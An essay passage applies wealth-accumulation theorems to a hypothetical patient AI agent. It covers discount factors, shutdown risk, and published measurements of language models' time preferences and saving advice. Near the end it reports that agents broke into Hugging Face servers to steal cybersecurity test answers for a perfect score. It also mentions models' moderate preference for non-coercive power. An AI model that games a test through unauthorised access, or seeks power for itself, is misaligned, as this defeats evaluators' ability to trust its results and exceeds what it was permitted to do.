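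Even this small weight can reverse the effect of mortality if the marginal utility of bequests falls more slowly than that of consumption. For example, the wealth of the saver without an annuity shrinks by 0.3 percent a year. But if her marginal utility from bequeathing W is 0.1/W, while her marginal utility from consumption is still C^(−2), her wealth grows for as long as she lives, provided she starts with more than about 1,670. As with a taste for wealth, the share of her wealth that she spends goes to zero, so her wealth eventually grows by nearly the full return.

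The condition for the population then changes from LÞ/G < 1 to LR/G < 1. At a 4 percent return and a 2.5 percent chance of death, LR is 1.014, so average wealth stays in proportion to average income only if average income grows by more than 1.4 percent a year. This again assumes that heirs start with nothing.

Whatever a saver puts into an annuity is lost to her heirs. In *The distribution of wealth and redistributive policies* (Benhabib and Bisin 2006), people with logarithmic utility from both consumption and bequests divide their wealth between annuities and an ordinary asset that they can leave to a child. If the interest rate is 4 percent, the annual chance of death 2.5 percent and the discount rate 2 percent, someone who doesn't care about bequests puts everything into annuities, earns 6.5 percent a year on her wealth and spends 4.5 percent of it. Someone who cares enough to keep 60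 percent in the ordinary asset for her child earns 5 percent and spends 3 percent. Both get richer by 2 percent a year, so the wish to leave a bequest doesn't change how fast a person accumulates wealth, but it does let her family keep most of that wealth when she dies.

In the extreme case where a parent values her child's utility as much as her own, Benhabib and Bisin find that she buys no annuities and leaves everything to the child. She spends the same share of her wealth as someone who will never die, and the family accumulates wealth like a single immortal saver. Wealth still has a stationary Pareto distribution in their full model, because some people die without leaving anything and the government taxes capital to support those born poor.

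Carroll and Shanker cite findings that the great majority of households leave bequests worth less than 2 percent of their lifetime earnings, which suggests that these bequests are largely accidental. But Carroll (1998), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argues that no model in which people save only for their own or their heirs' consumption can explain how much the richest households save. He concludes that they either value wealth as an end in itself or get something like power or status from it. Ma and Toda also cite work by Fella and colleagues, who estimated similar bequest motives for households with and without children. If the richest households save for the sake of wealth itself, satiation in consumption wouldn't stop them from saving, and the prospect of death would give them little reason to spend.

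## Whether a highly patient AI agent would accumulate without bound

The theorems describe a saver only by her preferences, income, return and lifespan, so they could in principle apply to an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues goals over many steps without constant supervision. The agent's wealth would grow without bound if it valued using resources year after year, discounted the future only a little, kept what it saved, earned a lasting return, never became satiated and wasn't soon shut down.

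The conclusion follows from these premises, but it is much less clear that a real agent would meet them. No published work seems to have applied the theorems to an AI saver, so the cases here are calculations, not findings about existing systems. They use γ = 2 unless stated otherwise.

### A patient agent with a 4 percent return

Suppose the agent has a discount factor of 0.999 a year, a return of 4 percent and no income growth. Its βR is 1.039 and its Þ is 1.019. Once it is rich, it spends 2.0 percent of its holdings each year, and its holdings grow by 1.9 percent a year, doubling every 36 years.

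A highly patient AI agent can accumulate wealth even if it starts with none. With a guaranteed income of 1 a year, it spends only 0.52 in the first year and saves the rest. After a century, its savings are worth about 150 years' income. A saver with β = 0.96 in the same position would want to spend 1.02 in the first year, slightly more than its income.

At this return, wealth diverges for any β above 0.962, and greater patience mainly makes it grow faster. At β = 0.97, a rich agent's holdings grow by only 0.4 percent a year.

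If the agent's income grows by 3 percent a year and has the same permanent shocks as that of Carroll and Shanker's baseline household, its strong growth impatience factor is 0.9996. Because this is just below 1, the agent has a target for the ratio of its resources to its income, although the level of its resources still diverges. The target could be very high, since the ceiling derived earlier is about 2,200 years' income in this case.

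This result is sensitive to the return. The individual target disappears above 4.1 percent, the ratio has no stationary distribution above 5.1 percent, and growth impatience fails above 6.2 percent.

### What the agent uses resources for

For an AI agent, consumption might mean running computations, buying electricity or hiring people. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* examines whether owning assets could discipline agents whose actions nobody can trace to a responsible person or company. It argues that any agent that wants to keep existing needs computing power, and that most agents with goals in the outside world will need things that humans sell. But some agents might want very little, such as the essay's hypothetical agent that only wants to analyse Proust all day. Once it could pay for that permanently, it would be satiated and have no reason to save more.

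Some goals leave a patient agent with no optimal plan. An agent that wants to prove as many theorems as possible, each at the same cost, has a γ of zero because it values the thousandth theorem as much as the first. With β = 0.999, a 4 percent return, and no other income, an agent has an optimal plan only if γ is above about 0.974. Below that, it always gains by reinvesting for another year, so it never proves anything. With a deadline, the theorem prover's optimal plan would be to invest everything until the last year and then spend it all.

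We also have to measure the return in what the agent uses. Suppose it cares only about how much computing it does, and computing gets 30 percent cheaper every year. A dollar saved at 4 percent then buys 49 percent more computing next year. The agent wants its use of computing to grow by 22 percent a year, but its money holdings shrink by 15 percent a year. Its wealth therefore grows without bound when measured in computations, even though it runs down in dollars. With γ = 2, a rich agent's money holdings shrink whenever the price of computing falls by more than 3.75 percent a year.

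According to the essay, competition among agents is likely to push up the price of computing instead. If that price rose 2 percent a year, the agent's money holdings would grow 2.9 percent a year, but its use of computing would grow only 0.9 percent.

### Keeping what it saves

AI agents cannot currently hold assets legally. According to the essay, several American states have introduced bills to bar AI from legal personhood, while President Milei of Argentina has proposed letting agents own and manage companies. An agent might get around a ban by paying a person to open an account for it, or by holding cryptocurrency.

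It is also unclear what would own the money. An agent is typically a program that repeatedly calls a language model, and its operators can change the model, the program or the stored memories. Saving makes sense only for something that expects to benefit later. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose an "algorithmic corporation" that would hold assets under a cryptographic key, regardless of which software was using the key, but their proposal assumes a human owner of record.

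In economic models of AI, people usually do the saving. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), households own the stock of AI capacity and add to it out of their income, so the discount factor that matters is theirs. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, also write about human owners. They expect the most patient owners and their heirs to end up with nearly everything once AI can do all work.

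The agent's wealth still diverges under partial property rights if the losses are small. If taxes, theft and fees together take a fixed share of its holdings every year, its return falls, and βR drops to 1 when that share reaches 3.75 percent. A tax on interest alone would have to take 97.5 percent of the interest to have the same effect, because an agent with β = 0.999 keeps accumulating at any return above 0.1 percent. Trammell and Patel think that, after full automation, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital or its income will be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. These figures suggest that a modest tax on capital could stop the most patient savers from accumulating without bound, but a tax on its income would have to take nearly all of it.

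### Shutdown

If the agent cares only about its own operation, a risk of shutdown works like the chance of death for a saver without an annuity. With no income growth, its wealth is bounded if the risk is above 3.75 percent a year (an expected life of about 27 years). While it runs, a rich agent's wealth grows by 0.9 percent a year if the risk is 2 percent and shrinks by about 0.7 percent a year if the risk is 5 percent. An agent that expected a newer model to replace it within a year or two would be far more impatient than most people.

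The risk of shutdown matters less if the agent cares about a goal that outlasts it. For example, an agent that wants a forest to survive loses little from being switched off if a successor with the same goal takes over its holdings. The risk then hardly lowers its effective discount factor, and its savings keep growing by close to 1.9 percent a year under its successors.

### Returns that fall as holdings grow

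A small investor can treat the return as fixed, but the return eventually falls for an agent whose holdings grow without bound, because the agent uses up its best opportunities first. Suppose the return on an additional unit starts at 4 percent and halves each time the agent's holdings quadruple. Without risk, the agent stops accumulating when this return has fallen to its own discount rate. With a discount factor β of 0.99, it stops at about 16 times its initial holdings. The multiple rises to about 1,600 for β = 0.999 and about 160,000 for β = 0.9999.

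If returns eventually fall towards zero, every agent with a discount factor β below 1 stops accumulating at some level of wealth, though that level may be enormous for a very patient agent. If the return instead levels off at 0.5 percent, the agent with β = 0.99 still stops accumulating, but the agent with β = 0.999 never does.

Whether returns will fall depends partly on how well machines can replace workers. Trammell and Patel explain that a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so accumulating capital has tended to lower interest rates and raise wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports the view that capital has not been a good substitute for labor, at least in the United States. If robots could do all the work, they argue, additional robots would stay useful, and accumulating capital would no longer push returns down. This argument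 applies to a fully automated economy, which does not yet exist.

Saving can also push returns down. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which AI capital shifts income towards owners who save a lot, which lowers the interest rate over time.

The limit is stricter for an economy as a whole, because under Stachurski and Toda's assumptions, βR can't exceed 1 in a stationary economy of infinitely lived savers. If it included many agents with β = 0.999, the safe return could not stay above 0.1 percent. Households with β = 0.96 would then have a βR of at most 0.961 and hold little more than a buffer. The patient agents would probably own most of the wealth, but their holdings would be bounded because the economy's total wealth is bounded.

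In a growing economy, an agent's wealth can grow without bound while its share of total wealth shrinks. If the economy grows by 3 percent a year and the return is 4 percent, a rich agent's holdings grow by 1.9 percent a year, and its share falls by almost two thirds in a century. At a 7 percent return, its share rises by 0.4 percent a year. The share stops shrinking at a return of 6.2 percent, where growth impatience fails. An agent's holdings can't outgrow the economy forever, because the agent would eventually own everything.

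### Steps, years and training discounts

Developers often train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it earns more reward. The usual objective is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor once for every step of delay. *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses this objective to describe people, firms and other agents that accumulate capital. A higher discount factor makes such an agent more far-sighted.

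A discount factor of 0.99 per step implies much less patience than 0.99 per year, because a step may last a few hours or a fraction of a second. The table gives the equivalent yearly factor for an agent that takes 1,000 steps a year.

| Discount factor per step | Discount factor per year | βR at a 4 percent return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.368 | 0.38 |
| 0.9999 | 0.905 | 0.94 |
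| 0.99999 | 0.990 | 1.03 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 1.04 |

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the agent gives utility a year from now less than one ten-thousandth the weight of utility today. It would be patient enough to accumulate wealth without bound at a 4 percent annual interest rate only if it took fewer than four steps a year.

The trained system need not have the same discount factor as the one used in training. That factor determines how much later rewards count when the training algorithm adjusts the system. Training produces behaviour that scores well, and many different preferences could lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an agent practises managing a simulated fund in short episodes and learns to spend 2 percent of the fund each simulated year. If it later follows this rule with real money at a 4 percent return, its holdings grow by 1.9 percent a year. They grow without end,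 as do those of the optimal saver with β = 0.999, even though the agent may never have weighed the distant future.

Training without discounting doesn't guarantee patience either, because it ignores rewards after the end of an episode. Language models also learn from large amounts of text before any reinforcement learning. *Utility Engineering* (2025) infers models' preferences from their choices between pairs of outcomes. It finds that larger models have more similar preferences and suggests that similar training text is a main reason.

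Studies that apply reinforcement learning to household saving don't settle whether a highly patient AI agent would accumulate without bound. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025) assumes that βR is below 1, so its results don't show how a learning agent would save if βR were above 1.

### Measured time preferences

Several research groups have asked language models to choose between money now and money later. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, each choosing on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. It asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options half the time. The annual interest rate that best fits a model's choices ranges from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

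If we treat these rates as the models' own discount rates, only GPT-5 mini and o4-mini have a βR above 1 at a 4 percent return, and only slightly. But the rates may not measure patience. A user who can earn 5 percent elsewhere should refuse to wait for a lower return, however patient she is. A model that chose well for her would therefore reveal its estimate of market interest rates, not its own time preference.

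*Utility Engineering* had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve, in which a sum delayed by d years is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value. Hyperbolic curves also fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. An agent with such preferences is more patient about the distant future than the near future, so it doesn't have the single discount factor β that the theorems require.

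Whether the agent's wealth grows without bound depends on whether it can keep to a plan. Suppose k is 0.1, the return is 4 percent, and the agent has no other income. If it could bind itself to today's plan, it would reduce its spending for about 15 years and then increase it forever, and its wealth would grow without bound. If it instead makes a new plan every year without expecting to, it spends about 3.8 percent of its wealth each year, which is almost exactly the sustainable share, so its wealth hardly changes.

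Comparisons with people have given conflicting results. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the same curve to choices over delays of one month to 50 years, and all the models it tested discounted the future more steeply than humans. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-question survey and found that k was three to eight times lower in language models than in people. If k is a daily rate, as is usual for this survey, the models valued a dollar due in a year at roughly 39 to 63 cents, compared with 17 cents for people. The models were still far less patient than a β of 0.96 implies.

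### Saving advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, studied saving decisions more directly. They asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending, saving and investing. They then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year of their adult lives, and looked for the β and γ that would make an optimal saver behave most like them. The best fit was a γ of 5.3 and a β of 1.034, which, taken literally, means caring more about next year than about this year.

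With the ordinary requests, β was 1.054 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.032 for GPT-5.6 Terra. A structured prompt that listed each person's circumstances and mentioned life-cycle planning reduced β to 0.990 and γ to 4.7.

The table sets some of these results beside those of Fish and colleagues, again treating the implied interest rates as discount rates.

| Model | Task | β | βR at a 4 percent return |
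|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Money now or later | 0.893 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | Money now or later | 0.952 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 mini | Money now or later | 0.963 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | Advice, structured prompt | 0.990 | 1.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | Advice, ordinary requests | 1.034 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Advice, ordinary requests | 1.054 | 1.10 |

The advice may be cautious because it is meant for people, who tend to save less than they intend. Choukhmane and colleagues also find signs that the advice follows rules of thumb. Almost a third of the recommended saving rates are multiples of 10 percent, and more than 98 percent of the recommended withdrawals in retirement are at most 4 percent of assets. When simulated people lose their jobs, the model's advice is to cut spending by about half, roughly as much as their income falls, even if they have plenty of savings. An optimal saver would draw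 on her savings and hardly cut spending.

A rule of thumb can still make wealth grow without bound. An immortal agent that withdrew 4 percent of its assets every year would get richer forever at any steady return above 4.17 percent, regardless of its β, if it had one.

### Do language models have stable time preferences?

The best evidence for stability comes from Fish and colleagues, who scored how closely each model's choices matched a single interest rate, with 1 as a perfect match. Fifteen of the 16 models scored at least 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher. They also tested six of the models with 36 different user names added to the question. Differences between models explained 97.9 percent of the variation in the implied interest rates, and the names had no significant effect.

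This is a fairly easy test, however, because a user's name shouldn't affect the choice. Other changes matter more. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when prompts encouraged them to think about the future. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the amounts and delays and found that most models did not follow the expected pattern of being more willing to wait when the reward is larger or the wait is shorter.

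Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether 30 models could take account of a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, when only the earlier payment could arrive in time. The small model Qwen3-4B picked the late payment about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Several frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time. The researchers also altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term choice by about 3.4. They conclude that developers should set time preferences deliberately instead of leaving them to emerge from training.

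The more capable models seem to answer a given kind of question consistently, but that doesn't mean they have one discount factor for everything. GPT-5.2's implied β changed from 1.034 to 0.990 when the prompt changed, and models from the same families fall on opposite sides of βR = 1 in different tasks. No model in these experiments had its own money to save over many years, so the results can't show which side of the boundary such an agent would be on.

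### Accumulation and harm

In the theorems, a saver gets richer only by spending less than she receives. She can't steal or use her wealth to change the rules. An AI agent whose wealth grew without bound in this way might harm nobody, though agents might also do a great deal of damage without any savings. According to *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, seeking a perfect score rather than wealth.

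*Utility Engineering* scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and whether that power was coercive, and measured models' attitudes to the two kinds of power separately. Models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes that gave them non-coercive power. Larger models were generally strongly averse to coercive power, though some capable ones were not.

Legal accumulation might still lead to power over others. Trammell and Patel warn that highly concentrated ownership of capital would also concentrate political and military power. But *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* suggests that an agent with assets may behave more cautiously because it has something to lose, provided courts can reach those assets.

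AI can also become more dangerous as people accumulate AI capacity, even if the AI agents themselves save nothing. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, AI agents divert some household-owned capacity from productive use, which can cause large losses. In one simulation, such a loss reduces the next period's AI capacity by 20 percent. Because capacity is then scarcer, the agents have more reason to use it productively, and the probability of another loss falls from 4.88 to 2.97 percent. The agents' patience as savers does not affect the risk in this example.
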